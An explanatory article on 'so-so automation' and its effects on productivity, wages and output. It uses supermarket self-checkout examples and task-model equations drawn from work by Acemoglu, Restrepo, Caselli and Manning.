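# Automation that displaces workers without raising productivity

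## What does it mean to displace workers without raising productivity?

In labour economics, so-so automation is automation that displaces workers while lowering costs only slightly, so output barely rises. The usual examples are self-checkout machines and automated telephone lines. The economists Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo, then of Boston University, brought the term "so-so" into wide use in 2019. Automation is the use of machines or software for tasks that workers used to perform. A task is a unit of work needed to make a product or service, and a person or a machine can perform it. *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* (2019), a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives the example of shirt production, which requires design, knitting, processing, sales and accounting.

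People have since used the term in debates about AI. According to Bloomberg Law's *How ‘Meh’ AI Could Cost Companies More Than It Saves* (2025), Acemoglu fears mediocre tools that let companies cut jobs for almost no gain more than he fears an AI that could do everyone's job, which would at least make the economy far more productive.

Suppose ten cashiers, each earning $20 an hour, serve 200 customers an hour in a supermarket. The owner replaces four of them with self-checkout machines. The machines cost $76 an hour, including wear, upkeep and interest on the money invested in them, while the four cashiers cost $80. The supermarket still serves 200 customers an hour. The last column of the table adds a much better machine, which does the same job for $30 an hour.

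| | Ten cashiers | Six cashiers, machines at $76 | Six cashiers, machines at $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers served per hour | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Customers per cashier | 20 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Wage bill (total pay) per hour | $200 | $120 | $120 |
| Total cost per hour | $200 | $196 | $150 |
| Cost per customer | $1.00 | $0.98 | $0.75 |
| Output relative to all inputs (ten cashiers = 100) | 100 | 102 | 133 |

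### Which productivity?

Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. It rises by 67 percent with the $76 machines, although none of the six remaining cashiers works any faster. It rises by the same amount with the $30 machines, and would even with machines that cost $95 an hour and lost the shop money, because the figure depends only on how many people are left.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to all measured inputs, machines included. The shop now uses $196 worth of inputs to do what took $200 before, so TFP rises by about 2 percent. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What’s the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* illustrates TFP with three trench-digging crews. Alice's ten workers dig a mile a day by hand. Bob's two workers dig a mile a day with an excavator that costs as much as eight more employees. Bob's labour productivity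 is five times Alice's, but their TFP is equal. Carlos has two workers and an excavator like Bob's, and his crew digs a mile and a half a day. He gets more trench for the same outlay, so his TFP is higher than Alice's or Bob's.

The owner's profit rises by $4 an hour if prices stay the same. If the owner passes the whole saving on, customers gain 2 cents a visit, which is a twentieth of one percent of a $40 basket. Any split between them divides the same $4. This calculation leaves out the time customers spend scanning, which doesn't appear in anyone's accounts. In real supermarkets, according to World Commerce Review's *Rebalancing AI*, stores employ fewer cashiers, but groceries do not become much cheaper and food production does not expand.

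The claim that some automation displaces workers "without raising productivity" is about total factor productivity (TFP). It would nearly always be false of labour productivity, because removing people from a process raises output per person almost by arithmetic. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) sort technologies into five kinds and mark all five as raising labour productivity, including the kinds they think are bad for workers.

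In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* handbook, growth in labour productivity is roughly the sum of TFP growth, the contribution of extra capital per hour of work, and the contribution of changes in the workforce's skill and experience. At the shop, nearly all of the 67 percent comes from the extra capital.

Output per worker is also a poor guide to pay. In the main case of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI capital, automation raises output per worker more than it raises the wage. In the limiting case where AI capital is a perfect substitute for labour, the wage falls.

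Some economists and policy analysts think the distinction is misguided. ITIF's *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026), an essay from a Washington think tank on technology policy, argues that producing the same output with less labour is higher productivity, and that the displaced workers will produce something else. The second point is right and important. But the people, steel and software that went into the machines could also have produced something else, and at the shop those resources are worth $76 an hour. If the four cashiers find other work worth $80 an hour, society gains only $4 an hour, so the argument has very little force for this machine, though it has real force for the one that costs $30 an hour.

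ITIF also cites official survey figures to argue that displacement does not end a person's working life. About 66 percent of workers who had lost a job they had held for at least three years were employed again, rising to 74.5 percent among those aged 25 to 54, and most of those back in full-time work earned at least as much as before. This is good evidence that displacement is usually temporary. But the survey does not single out workers displaced by automation, and it does not measure whether automation itself creates enough new demand for labour, since a cashier displaced by a checkout machine may find work in a hospital that is growing for other reasons.

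### Three effects on the demand for labour

Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework separates three effects. The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labour when machines take over workers' tasks. At the shop, demand falls by four cashiers, or $80 an hour in pay.

When automation lowers costs and expands output, it raises demand for labour in the tasks people still do. This is called the productivity effect. A shop with lower prices, for example, sells more and needs more people to stack the shelves, and its customers have money left to spend elsewhere. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of spinning machines in the Industrial Revolution, which made yarn so cheap that mills needed more weavers to use it all.

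The reinstatement effect is the rise in demand for labour when new tasks appear that people do better than machines. In the NBER digest's example, the internet probably reduced the need for corporate librarians but also created work for web designers and search engine optimisers. The job title "data scientist" dates from 2008, and Acemoglu and colleagues report that by 2024, 246,000 people in the United States held such jobs, with median earnings of $113,000.

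These effects change both the wage bill, which is total pay, and the labour share, which is the portion of the value added in a firm, industry or economy that is paid to workers. The wage bill can grow while the labour share falls. If the checkout were a business of its own and still charged $200 an hour for its service, its labour share would drop from 100 percent to 60. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, conclude that automation always lowers the labour share, however good the machine is. Automation raises the total demand for labour only if the productivity effect outweighs the displacement effect, which depends heavily on the quality of the machine.

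### Why mediocre machines are the greater threat

In the same article, Acemoglu and Restrepo argued that the danger to jobs and wages comes from "so-so technologies", whose productivity gains are too small to make up for the displacement. Popular worry tends to focus instead on the most impressive machines. Their companion paper, *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019), defines a so-so technology as one that is "just good enough to be adopted" and not much more productive than the labour it replaces.

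Both machines at the shop take over the work of the same four cashiers, so the displacement effect is identical. The $76 machine frees $4 an hour for someone to spend on other things, enough to employ one person at the old wage for twelve minutes of every hour. The $30 machine frees $50 an hour, enough to employ two and a half people at that wage.

This count is crude because it leaves out two effects. A large fall in price can expand sales by far more than the money first saved, and some of what the shop pays for its machines becomes wages for the people who build and repair them. The second effect appears to be modest. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research on the United States since the Second World War, which tends to find that effects across sectors offset relatively little of automation's impact. The model gives the exact condition as an equation that weighs the cost saving against the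 tasks lost, but the basic idea is that a better machine displaces no more workers than a worse one and brings a larger gain to offset the displacement.

Acemoglu told MIT's news office that so-so technologies reduce a firm's costs a little but give it no reason to hire more workers or pay its remaining workers more (Dizikes, 2020, *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality*). Even a small saving is reason enough for a firm to adopt them. In an interview with MIT Sloan, the university's business school, Acemoglu gave the example of a company that spends $1 million on a slightly productive technology when it would have paid its workers the same amount. The company is no worse off, and the displaced workers' losses do not appear in its accounts.

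Whether a machine is "so-so" therefore depends on how its cost and quality compare with those of the labour it replaces, at a particular time and place. If the cashiers earned $25 an hour, the same $76 machines would cut the shop's checkout costs by almost 10 percent. Machines also improve. Acemoglu told MIT Sloan that within ten or fifteen years a kiosk might read the contents of a shopping cart without any scanning, and that this would be a really efficient way to check out.

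The same caution applies to Acemoglu and Restrepo's expectations of AI. They reasoned that AI was moving into work that people do very well, such as recognising speech and images, and that machines at first did unimpressively, so the resulting automation was likely to be so-so. The premise was fair for the machines of 2019, but speech recognition in particular is no longer a weak point, so the conclusion needs fresh evidence.

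### Technologies that are not so-so automation

Much new technology doesn't take over workers' tasks. An electric cable stripper lets an electrician finish an installation sooner, and imaging tools help doctors make faster and more accurate diagnoses. Other inventions improve machines in tasks that are already automated. In *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) call this the deepening of automation. The supermarket might first displace cashiers with the $76 machines, then switch to the $30 ones a few years later. The switch would save $46 an hour, most of the total gain, without displacing any more cashiers. Other inventions create new work. Ethernet networks and fibre-optic cable, for example, gave electricians new systems to plan, install and maintain.

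| Technology | Example | Do workers lose tasks? | Output relative to all inputs | Labour share | Demand for labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| So-so automation | Self-checkout | Yes | Rises little | Falls | Falls |
| Highly productive automation | Spinning machines | Yes | Rises a lot | Falls | Can rise or fall |
| Tools that help workers | Electric cable stripper | No | Rises | Hardly changes | Can rise or fall |
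| Better machines for tasks already automated | A cheaper checkout machine | No further loss | Rises | Hardly changes | Tends to rise |
| New tasks | Fibre-optic cabling | No, they gain tasks | Rises | Rises | Rises |

Most of the table's categories come from Acemoglu and colleagues, who stress that real technologies usually mix several of them. They also warn that a helpful tool can hurt the people who use it. If electric cable strippers lower the price of installation faster than demand grows, installers' earnings fall even though no machine has taken their job. They add a mixed category for tools that let less expert workers do what only experts could do before. For example, a pulse oximeter lets a medical technician read a patient's blood oxygen, which once required a blood draw, a laboratory and a doctor or nurse. The technician gains, but the specialists may lose.

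### A two-part test

Automation is so-so if machines or software take over workers' tasks but output relative to all inputs rises little.

Workers can lose tasks to machines without losing their jobs. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models an economy with a fixed workforce in which everyone finds work, so displacement means that tasks move to capital, and total employment cannot fall. Likewise, the supermarket might keep its four cashiers and have them stack shelves, but they would still have lost their checkout work. A shop might also lay off cashiers because customers have gone to a rival, or a company might move its telephone service to cheaper workers abroad, but no machine has displaced anyone in either case. A headcount or an employer's announcement alone therefore cannot show whether automation has displaced workers.

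Measuring the productivity gain means counting everything the new arrangement uses, including software fees, electricity, and the employee who helps when a scanner jams. It also means adjusting for quality, since worse service is less output even if the number of customers stays the same. How small a gain must be to count as "little" depends on how much work the machines took over. If cashiers earn $20 an hour, saving $4 an hour by replacing four of them recovers a twentieth of the displaced pay, while saving the same amount by replacing one recovers a fifth.

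So-so automation both displaces workers and fails to raise productivity. An office that pays for a chatbot nobody uses has wasted money, but it has displaced no one. A machine that halves a factory's costs and eliminates forty jobs may seriously harm forty people, but it is still highly productive. It isn't so-so automation, because it produces a large gain that could be shared with them.

National productivity figures are a poor test of the second condition, because TFP for a whole economy also changes with management, economies of scale and the shift of resources between firms, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics notes in its handbook. TFP can grow slowly in a decade when automation works very well in a few industries, or grow quickly despite many $76 machines. The most telling evidence comes from measuring inputs and outputs close to the task itself.

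## When does automation lower wages?

Automation lowers the average wage when the cost saving from new machines is too small to make up for the work that people lose to them. The saving needed depends heavily on how easily the economy can build more machines. With a fixed stock of machines, it has to be very large. If investors will finance as many machines as firms want at an unchanged price, any cost saving is enough, at least when all workers are alike. Much of the theoretical dispute about automation and wages is about which case is closer to reality and how easily displaced workers can move to other work.

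### Tasks on a line

In older economic models, new technology makes workers or capital more effective at everything they do. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) argued in *Modeling Automation* that automation instead lets machines take over particular tasks from people. Their alternative, the task model, builds on a 1998 paper by the economist Joseph Zeira.

The tasks in an economy can be arranged along a line by how good people are at them compared with machines, with people's advantage increasing from left to right. Machines can do the tasks to the left of some threshold, and only people can do the rest. Automation moves the threshold to the right.

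Machines and people are perfect substitutes within a single task. *Automation* (Restrepo, 2023), a review of the research, gives the examples of a robot that welds car parts and a software system that receives and dispatches sales orders. Across the whole economy, machines and people are much weaker substitutes, because every task is needed and machines can do only some of them.

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo derive total output, *Y*, from this picture:

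$$Y=\Pi\left[\Gamma^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}(A_L L)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-\Gamma)^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}(A_K K)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here *L* is the amount of labour and *K* the amount of capital, which for present purposes means machines. The two *A* terms measure how productive labour and capital are in general. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily producers shift towards tasks that become cheaper. Γ is labour's weight in production, which depends on how much of the line lies to the right of the threshold, and Π is a productivity term that also depends on where the threshold lies. The share of output that goes to workers is

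$$s_L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{1-\Gamma}{\Gamma}\left(\dfrac{R/A_K}{W/A_L}\right)^{1-\sigma}}$$

where *W* is the wage and *R* is the rental rate of capital, meaning what it costs to use a machine for a year, including interest and wear. The labour share can change because wages or rental rates change, or because Γ does. In the older models only the first route existed. Automation works through the second, since moving the threshold to the right lowers Γ.

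According to Restrepo's review, automation always lowers labour's share of costs within the firm or industry that automates, at given wages. If automated tasks become cheaper and firms can't do without the others, the share of spending that goes to the automated tasks shrinks, but this only partly offsets the fall in labour's share. Suppose labour's share of costs is 60 percent, σ is one half, and the machines do their new tasks at half the old cost. By Restrepo's formula, the cheaper tasks then offset a little under a fifth of the fall. Even if the machines were free, they would offset only 60 percent of it. The result is less certain for the economy as a whole, because automation also changes wages and moves spending between industries.

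### With a fixed number of machines and workers

The algebra becomes much easier if each task takes a fixed share of total spending, which is the case σ = 1. Let the line run from 0 to 1, and let *k* be the share of tasks that machines do. Machine owners then receive *kY* and workers receive (1 − *k*)*Y*, whatever happens to wages and rental rates. It follows that

$$R=\frac{kY}{K},\qquad W=\frac{(1-k)Y}{L}$$

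Since every task takes the same amount of spending, capital spreads evenly over the machines' tasks and labour spreads evenly over the rest. If one machine produces *m(x)* units of task *x* and one worker produces *h(x)* units, output is given by

$$\ln Y=\int_0^k \ln\!\left(m(x)\frac{K}{k}\right)dx+\int_k^1 \ln\!\left(h(x)\frac{L}{1-k}\right)dx$$

Now move the threshold by a small amount, *dk*. The task at the threshold passes from people to machines, and output changes by the difference between what the machines produce there and what the people did. The move also spreads the machines more thinly, over more tasks, and concentrates the workers in fewer. In logs the first of these costs exactly *dk* and the second gains exactly *dk*, so they cancel. Only the change at the threshold is left:

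$$d\ln Y=\left[\ln\!\left(m(k)\frac{K}{k}\right)-\ln\!\left(h(k)\frac{L}{1-k}\right)\right]dk$$

From the equations for *R* and *W*, *K/k* equals *Y/R* and *L*/(1 − *k*) equals *Y/W*. After substitution, *Y* drops out:

$$d\ln Y=\ln\!\left(\frac{W/h(k)}{R/m(k)}\right)dk=g\,dk$$

*g* is the log of the ratio of the task's cost when people do it to its cost when machines do it. It is zero when the two costs are equal, about 0.05 when people cost 5 percent more, and 0.69 when they cost twice as much. Small changes in a log are close to percentage changes.

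The wage follows from *W* = (1 − *k*)*Y/L*. With *L* fixed, its change is the change in output plus the change in labour's share:

$$d\ln W=g\,dk-\frac{dk}{1-k}$$

The first term is the productivity effect and the second is the displacement effect.

Suppose automation raises the share of tasks done by machines from 40 to 42 percent, so *dk* is 0.02. In the table, output before the change is 100.

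| | Before | People cost 5% more than machines | People cost twice as much | People cost 5.3 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 100.1 | 101.4 | 103.4 |
| Income of machine owners | 40 | 42.0 | 42.6 | 43.4 |
| Total wages | 60 | 58.1 | 58.8 | 60.0 |
| Change in the wage | – | −3.2% | −2.0% | About zero |

When workers cost only 5 percent more than the machines, output rises by 0.1 percent and the wage falls by about 3.2 percent. Machine owners gain about 2.0 percent of output and workers lose about 1.9 percent, so nearly all of the owners' gain is a transfer from workers. When workers cost twice as much as the machines, output rises by 1.4 percent, but the wage still falls by about 2 percent.

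For the wage to rise, *g* must be greater than 1/(1 − *k*). When *k* is 0.40, *g* must exceed 1.67, which means people must cost about 5.3 times as much as the machines. In the supermarket from the earlier example, four cashiers cost $80 an hour. Self-checkout machines at $76 an hour have a *g* of 0.05, as in the table's first case. The better machines at $30 an hour have a *g* of about 0.98, and if automation across the economy were that good, the wage would still fall by 1.4 percent. The machines would have to cost about $15 an hour for the wage not to fall.

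The hurdle also rises as automation advances. It is about 2.7 times when machines do almost no tasks, 5.3 times when they do 40 percent and 12 times when they do 60 percent, because losing the same number of tasks hurts workers more when they have fewer left.

The value of *g* changes as machines take over tasks. Displaced workers compete for the remaining tasks, which pushes wages down, and firms compete for the fixed stock of machines, which pushes the rental rate up. Over the move from 0.40 to 0.42, the wage falls by about 8 percent relative to the rental rate, so the 5 percent in the table is best read as an average over the newly automated tasks. If the machines are equally good at all of them, the advantage starts at a little over 9 percent and has almost vanished by the end. Firms would stop automating soon afterwards, even if machines were technically able to do more.

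These harsh results come largely from assuming that the number of machines is fixed, so any machine used for a new task has to be moved from an old one. That assumption might describe an economy in the first months after an invention, but firms can order more machines over time.

### If the economy can build more machines

The main theoretical objection to the claim that automation can lower wages assumes that all workers are alike and that more machines can always be rented at the same rate, because people save more whenever the return on capital begins to rise. Under these assumptions, better technology cannot lower the wage.

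Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) traces the argument to a 1965 book by Herbert Simon, *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. Simon began by asking what had happened to the horses. People bred fewer horses when demand for them fell, but the number of workers doesn't adjust to demand in that way, which makes labour the scarce input. If a new technique makes production cheaper, competition between firms will pass the saving on to someone. Suppliers of capital can't keep it, because any extra return attracts more capital until the return falls back to its original level, so the saving goes to workers.

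Caselli and Manning (2019), in *Robot arithmetic*, rediscovered the result and made it far more general. The simplest version of their proof takes three lines. Workers receive whatever output is left after firms have paid for materials and capital:

$$wL=F(L,X,K;\theta)-X-(r+\delta)K$$

*F* is total output, *X* is materials, *r* is the interest rate, δ is the rate at which capital wears out, and θ is the state of technology. When θ improves, firms will change how much material and capital they use. But they were already using each up to the point where one more unit produced just enough to pay for itself, so small changes in *X* and *K* add nothing to what is left over for workers. The only remaining effect is the direct one, which is that the same inputs now produce more. Hence

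$$L\,\frac{dw}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial F}{\partial\theta}>0$$

The proof does not depend on whether the technology replaces workers or helps them.

The task model leads to the same place. Under competition, the price of output equals the cost of producing it, so a cost saving has to show up as higher pay for labour or for capital:

$$g\,dk=(1-k)\,d\ln W+k\,d\ln R$$

If the rental rate is constant, the last term is zero and the wage changes by

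$$d\ln W=\frac{g\,dk}{1-k}$$

This can't be negative, because firms don't adopt machines that cost more than the people they replace. In the example with *g* at 0.05, the wage rises by about 0.17 percent instead of falling by 3.2 percent. If people cost twice as much as machines, the wage rises by about 2.3 percent.

The displacement effect still reduces labour's share from 60 percent to 58. But the stock of machines now grows by almost 9 percent and output by about 3.6 percent, so 58 percent of the new total is slightly more than 60 percent of the old one. Of the extra 3.6 units of output, about 3.5 pay for the additional machines. The remaining 0.1, which is the same 0.1 percent gain in TFP as before, goes to workers. So-so automation in this economy therefore doesn't lower the average wage, but it raises it very little.

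Caselli and Manning's working paper (2017) sets out three results for economies with many goods and many sorts of workers. The average real wage rises if investment goods, such as machinery, don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods, and most data show that their relative price has been falling. At least one group of workers must gain whatever happens to that price. If workers can move freely between occupations, every group gains.

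These results refute the claim that automation must eventually impoverish workers simply because it displaces them. But Caselli and Manning assume that the interest rate stays constant, that doubling all inputs doubles output, and that markets are competitive. If robots required a rare earth mineral that nobody could produce more of, the mineral's owners might collect the gains instead of workers. Wages could fall if new technology let firms charge higher markups over cost. Caselli and Manning also compare only economies that have finished adjusting, so their results don't show what happens during the adjustment.

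Labour also has to stay scarce. Caselli and Manning point out that if robots become identical to people, labour is no longer the one input that nobody can manufacture. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy where computers can do all economically valuable work. Wages in that economy converge to the cost of the computing resources needed to reproduce a person's work, and labour's share of national income goes to zero.

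### Why more machines may cost more

Simon noticed an exception. A new technique that needs far more capital than the old one could make capital scarce, push interest rates up sharply and lower wages. Caselli and Manning treat a rising interest rate as "a hypothetical possibility" because in standard models the rate depends on growth and on how impatient people are. They saw no particular reason why technology should make people more impatient.

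*Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) gives a reason, unrelated to impatience, why automation permanently raises the return on wealth. The standard model treats households as one family that lives forever and saves until the return on capital falls back to a fixed level. In the paper's model, households occasionally lose everything they have accumulated, for example because a business fails or heirs spend the family fortune. Automation requires a larger stock of capital relative to wages. Because fortunes keep being lost and others must build new ones, households will build up that larger stock only if the return stays permanently higher.

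Wages then no longer receive the whole cost saving, because the rental rate can also change. Suppose capital receives 34.5 percent of income and automation raises TFP by 2.5 percent. If the rental rate rises by 10 percent (about one percentage point at the model's starting level), capital owners receive an additional 3.45 percent of income. This exceeds the 2.5 percent gain, so the wage has to fall by somewhat more than 1 percent to make up the difference.

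Moll and colleagues work through the full adjustment in a numerical example based on the United States. Automation raises capital's share of income from 34.5 percent to 43 percent between 1980 and 2014, and machines do the newly automated tasks at 30 percent lower cost. TFP rises by 2.5 percent, output rises by 11 percent, and the return on wealth rises from 6.5 to 7.2 percent. The average wage is 3 percent lower in 2020 than it would have been without the automation, and 1 percent lower in the long run.

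With the same numbers, the two simple wage formulas give a fall of about 11 percent if there is no new capital and a rise of about 4 percent if the rental rate is constant. The long-run fall of 1 percent is much closer to the second figure. Moll and colleagues also assume that savers respond strongly, supplying roughly 50 percent more capital for each additional percentage point of return. Wages still fall instead of rising, because the productivity gain is so small that a slight rise in the return is enough to cancel it. With a larger cost saving, wages would have risen despite the same increase in the return. Limited capital supply therefore matters most when automation is so-so.

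Whether returns have risen depends on which returns are measured. Interest rates on US government debt have fallen for decades, which seems to count against the theory. Moll and colleagues argue that the relevant return is what investors earn on their whole wealth, including shares and business capital, and they estimate that it rose by 0.5 to 2 percentage points after 1980. This rise fits their account but does not prove it, since economists have also proposed that growing market power widened the gap between business returns and safe interest rates.

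Even if capital supply is perfectly elastic in the long run, automation can lower wages in the short run. In *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018) study an economy in which only capitalists and skilled workers save, and robots replace human labour more easily than older kinds of capital do. Automation is good for growth and bad for equality in nearly all versions of their model, and in the main version real wages fall in the short run.

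### Workers who cannot easily change jobs

The elastic-capital result also concerns an average. Suppose that clerks do 15 percent of the economy's tasks, other workers do 45 percent and machines do 40 percent. Machines then take over 2 of the clerks' 15 percentage points, doing those tasks for 5 percent less than the clerks cost. Capital expands at a constant rental rate, as in the objection, but clerks can't do anyone else's job.

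Output rises by 3.6 percent, as before. Other workers still do 45 percent of the tasks, so their wages also rise by 3.6 percent. Clerks, who account for a quarter of the wage bill, see their share of output fall from 15 percent to 13 percent and their wages fall by about 10 percent. The average wage still rises by 0.17 percent, exactly the increase given by the formula for identical workers.

A better machine does little to help the clerks. If they had cost twice as much as the machines, their wages would still fall by about 8 percent. For their wages to rise, they would need to have cost around 20 times as much. This is because the displaced tasks are a large share of the clerks' work but a small share of all work, and everybody shares the benefits of cheaper production.

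The assumption that clerks can do nothing else is extreme. In practice some would become receptionists or carers and compete with the people already in those jobs. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks At Work*, call these ripple effects. The displaced group's wage falls, so employers give it some tasks that other groups used to do, which puts downward pressure on those groups' wages. Ripple effects reduce the clerks' wage loss and shift part of it to the workers most like them. If clerks could move freely into any job, every group's wage would rise by the same 0.17 percent.

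Caselli and Manning think that free movement between occupations is not a bad approximation over long periods, because employment in many occupations has changed hugely while relative wages have changed much less. This is reasonable for people choosing a career, who can avoid clerical work if its prospects look poor, but a fifty-year-old clerk has far fewer options. Restrepo concludes that automation can reduce displaced workers' real wages if they can't move to other tasks and the productivity gains are modest. These conditions can hold for a large group of people even while the average wage rises.

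Since total income goes up, a government could in principle tax the winners and leave every worker better off. Caselli and Manning say this would not require a tax on robots, but they acknowledge that it may be politically difficult, especially when the winners and losers live in different countries. A so-so technology also raises total income only slightly, so most of what could be redistributed is what some workers have gained at the expense of others. In the example, the clerks lose about 1.5 units of output and other workers gain about 1.6.

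### Why labour scarcity makes a machine more productive

*g* depends on the cost of both labour and the machine, so the same machine can be a great improvement in one country and worthless in another.

From the equations for *W* and *R*, the ratio of the wage to the rental rate is

$$\frac{W}{R}=\frac{1-k}{k}\cdot\frac{K}{L}$$

If two countries have the same technology but the second has twice as much capital per worker, labour is scarcer in the second and its wage is twice as high relative to the rental rate of capital. If people cost 5 percent more than a new machine in the first country, they cost 2.1 times as much as the machine in the second. Moving 2 percent of tasks to the machine then raises output by 0.1 percent in the first country and 1.5 percent in the second. In a third country, with half as much capital per worker as the first, people would cost about half as much as the machine,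 so no firm would buy it.

The displacement effect is the same in both countries that automate, but with fixed capital, the wage falls by 3.2 percent in the first and by 1.9 percent in the second. The difference comes from the value of the labour that the machine frees. Other firms have valuable work for displaced workers where labour is scarce, but where it is plentiful, their next jobs add little more to output than the cost of the machinery that replaced them. Restrepo makes the same point about skills, arguing that automation saves the most when it replaces skills that are hard to find.

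A high wage can reflect scarcity, but it may also include a worker rent, which is pay beyond what the person could earn in the next best job. When a firm automates a job that pays such a rent, it saves more than the economy gains.

Automation can also end the labor shortage that made it worthwhile. A firm that automates because it can't find staff displaces few or no workers. But if firms across the economy automate the same tasks while the stock of machines grows slowly, wages fall relative to the cost of renting machines, and later machines save much less money than the first ones did.

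### When the machines improve

Better machines for tasks that are already automated, such as the new inventory software that Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo describe, displace nobody further. In the simple model, suppose machines become *q* percent more productive at all their tasks. The threshold stays where it is, so labour's share stays at 1 − *k* and only the first part of the output equation changes:

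$$d\ln Y=d\ln W=kq$$

When machines improve, output and wages rise together, even if the number of machines is fixed. After the so-so automation in the example, machines do 42 percent of tasks and the wage is 3.2 percent lower. An improvement of about 8 percent in all the economy's machines would return the wage to its original level. If σ is not equal to 1, the labour share may rise or fall slightly, but Acemoglu and colleagues find that these improvements always raise real wages.

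The improvement must be much larger if only the new machines get better, since they do just 2 percent of the economy's tasks. If they begin like the $76 checkout and later become like the $30 one, output and wages rise by about 1.9 percent as they improve. The wage still ends up 1.4 percent below its level before automation, the same as if firms had waited for the $30 machines. But workers bear all of the displacement at the beginning, and the gains arrive only as the machines improve.

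Research that improves existing machines often automates new tasks as well. Cameras that recognise groceries make self-checkouts faster, but they may also allow machines to check for theft or restock shelves, which would shift more tasks from workers to machines.

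## Can automation that pays for the firm lower the economy's output?

Automation can lower the economy's output even when it saves money for the firm that adopts it. In the simplest competitive model this can't happen, because wages match what workers could produce elsewhere and automation doesn't affect the skills they acquire. Economists have recently studied two cases in which one of these assumptions fails. In the first, machines replace people who earn more than they could produce in any other job. In the second, machines take over junior work that would have prepared people for more productive senior jobs. In both cases, output is most likely to fall when the machine is only slightly cheaper than the labour it replaces.

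### When wages equal what workers could produce elsewhere

Suppose a firm pays a worker $30 an hour and can rent a machine that does the same work for $25. In a competitive labour market, the worker earns $30 because they would add $30 an hour to another firm's output. The economy gains the difference between what the displaced worker goes on to produce and what the machine costs. Here that is $5 an hour, the same amount the firm saves.

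If the machine cost $31, adopting it would waste a dollar, but no firm would rent it. Therefore, as long as automation doesn't change the skills people acquire, profit-seeking firms won't adopt any machine that would lower TFP.

The argument assumes that prices reflect the resources a firm uses. Taxes that favour equipment over labour can make that assumption false, and pressure from investors can lead firms to cut staff too soon, but output can fall without either.

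### When a wage includes a rent

Now suppose the worker earns $30 but could produce only $20 worth of output elsewhere. The other $10 is a worker rent.

| Per hour | Pay matches the worker's value elsewhere | Pay includes a $10 rent |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | $30 | $30 |
| What the worker could produce elsewhere | $30 | $20 |
| Cost of the machine | $25 | $25 |
| Gain to the firm | $5 | $5 |
| Loss to the worker | $0 | $10 |
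| Change in output, net of the machine's cost | +$5 | −$5 |

The firm faces the same two prices in both columns, so it makes the same choice. In the second column, the economy spends $25 on a machine to free a worker who then produces $20 of output. Half of the worker's $10 loss goes to the firm, or to its customers if competition forces prices down, and the economy loses the other half. Dizikes (2026) quotes Acemoglu in *Study*, an MIT News article, as saying, "You can reduce costs while reducing productivity."

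The example is a simple case of a result in Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, which the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in its May 2026 issue. Their Proposition 2 shows that firms inefficiently automate any task for which

$$\frac{w_g\,\mu_{gx}}{\psi_{gx}}>\frac{1}{\psi_{kx}\,q_x}>\frac{w_g\,\mu_g}{\psi_{gx}}$$

The subscript *g* labels a group of similar workers, and *x* is a task. The base wage, *w*, is what the group earns in jobs without rents. The first μ is the ratio of pay in task *x* to the base wage, and the μ on the right is the group's average ratio across all its tasks. The ψ terms measure how much of the task a worker or a machine completes, and *q* measures how cheaply the economy can build the machine.

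The left-hand term is therefore the task's cost at the wage the firm has to pay. The middle term is its cost with a machine, and the right-hand term is its cost if labour is valued at what it could earn elsewhere. For a worker who completes one unit an hour, the three terms in the example are $30, $25 and $20.

Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that automating overpaid jobs can make an economy less efficient. A firm that has to pay $30 stops hiring once another worker would add less than $30 to its output, so such jobs are scarce and the last person hired is still very productive. Someone planning the whole economy would put more people in these jobs, but automation moves people out of them.

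Extra pay for hardship is different. If the worker gets the extra $10 because the job is dangerous, measured output still falls by $5, but the worker escapes a danger worth $10. People are therefore $5 better off overall, so a planner would automate the job too.

### Why the firm doesn't simply cut the wage

A wage of $24 would seem to suit both sides. The worker would earn more than $20, and the firm would pay less than $25 and not need the machine. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that employment stays at the efficient level if firms and workers bargain efficiently, so their result depends on some obstacle to such deals.

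One obstacle is that employers can't watch everyone. Suppose workers who neglect the job can make an extra $10 an hour on the side, but the employer catches and fires half of them, who then take jobs paying $20 an hour. At a wage of $30, a worker who shirks has an even chance of making $40 or $20. The average is $30, the same as for honest work. At a wage of $24, shirking brings an average of $27, so workers would shirk, and the firm would save money on wages but lose the work it was paying for.

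Another obstacle arises when a firm has to spend money to create a position before it hires anyone, because the new employee can then bargain for part of the return. National union contracts, licensing boards and regulations can also keep wages up.

Output can fall even if rents are not completely rigid. If the worker in the example accepted a cut from $30 to $27, the $25 machine would still be cheaper, and the economy would still lose $5. The loss disappears only if the wage can fall below the cost of the machine.

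Rents also influence which jobs firms automate. If the $25 machine could do two jobs equally well, one paying $20 and the other $30, firms would automate only the better-paid job, even though the workers in both could produce $20 elsewhere. Even if inventors develop machines for both good and bad jobs, firms have more reason to buy the ones that replace good jobs.

### Estimating rents in the United States

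Acemoglu and Restrepo divide American workers into 500 groups by education, gender, age, race or ethnicity, and immigrant status, and compare the groups' wages in 1980 and 2016. They also estimate how many of each group's tasks machines took over. No survey recorded this directly, so they infer it from the industries where the group worked in 1980, how much it specialised in routine jobs there, and how much of the fall in each industry's labour share they can attribute to robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery.

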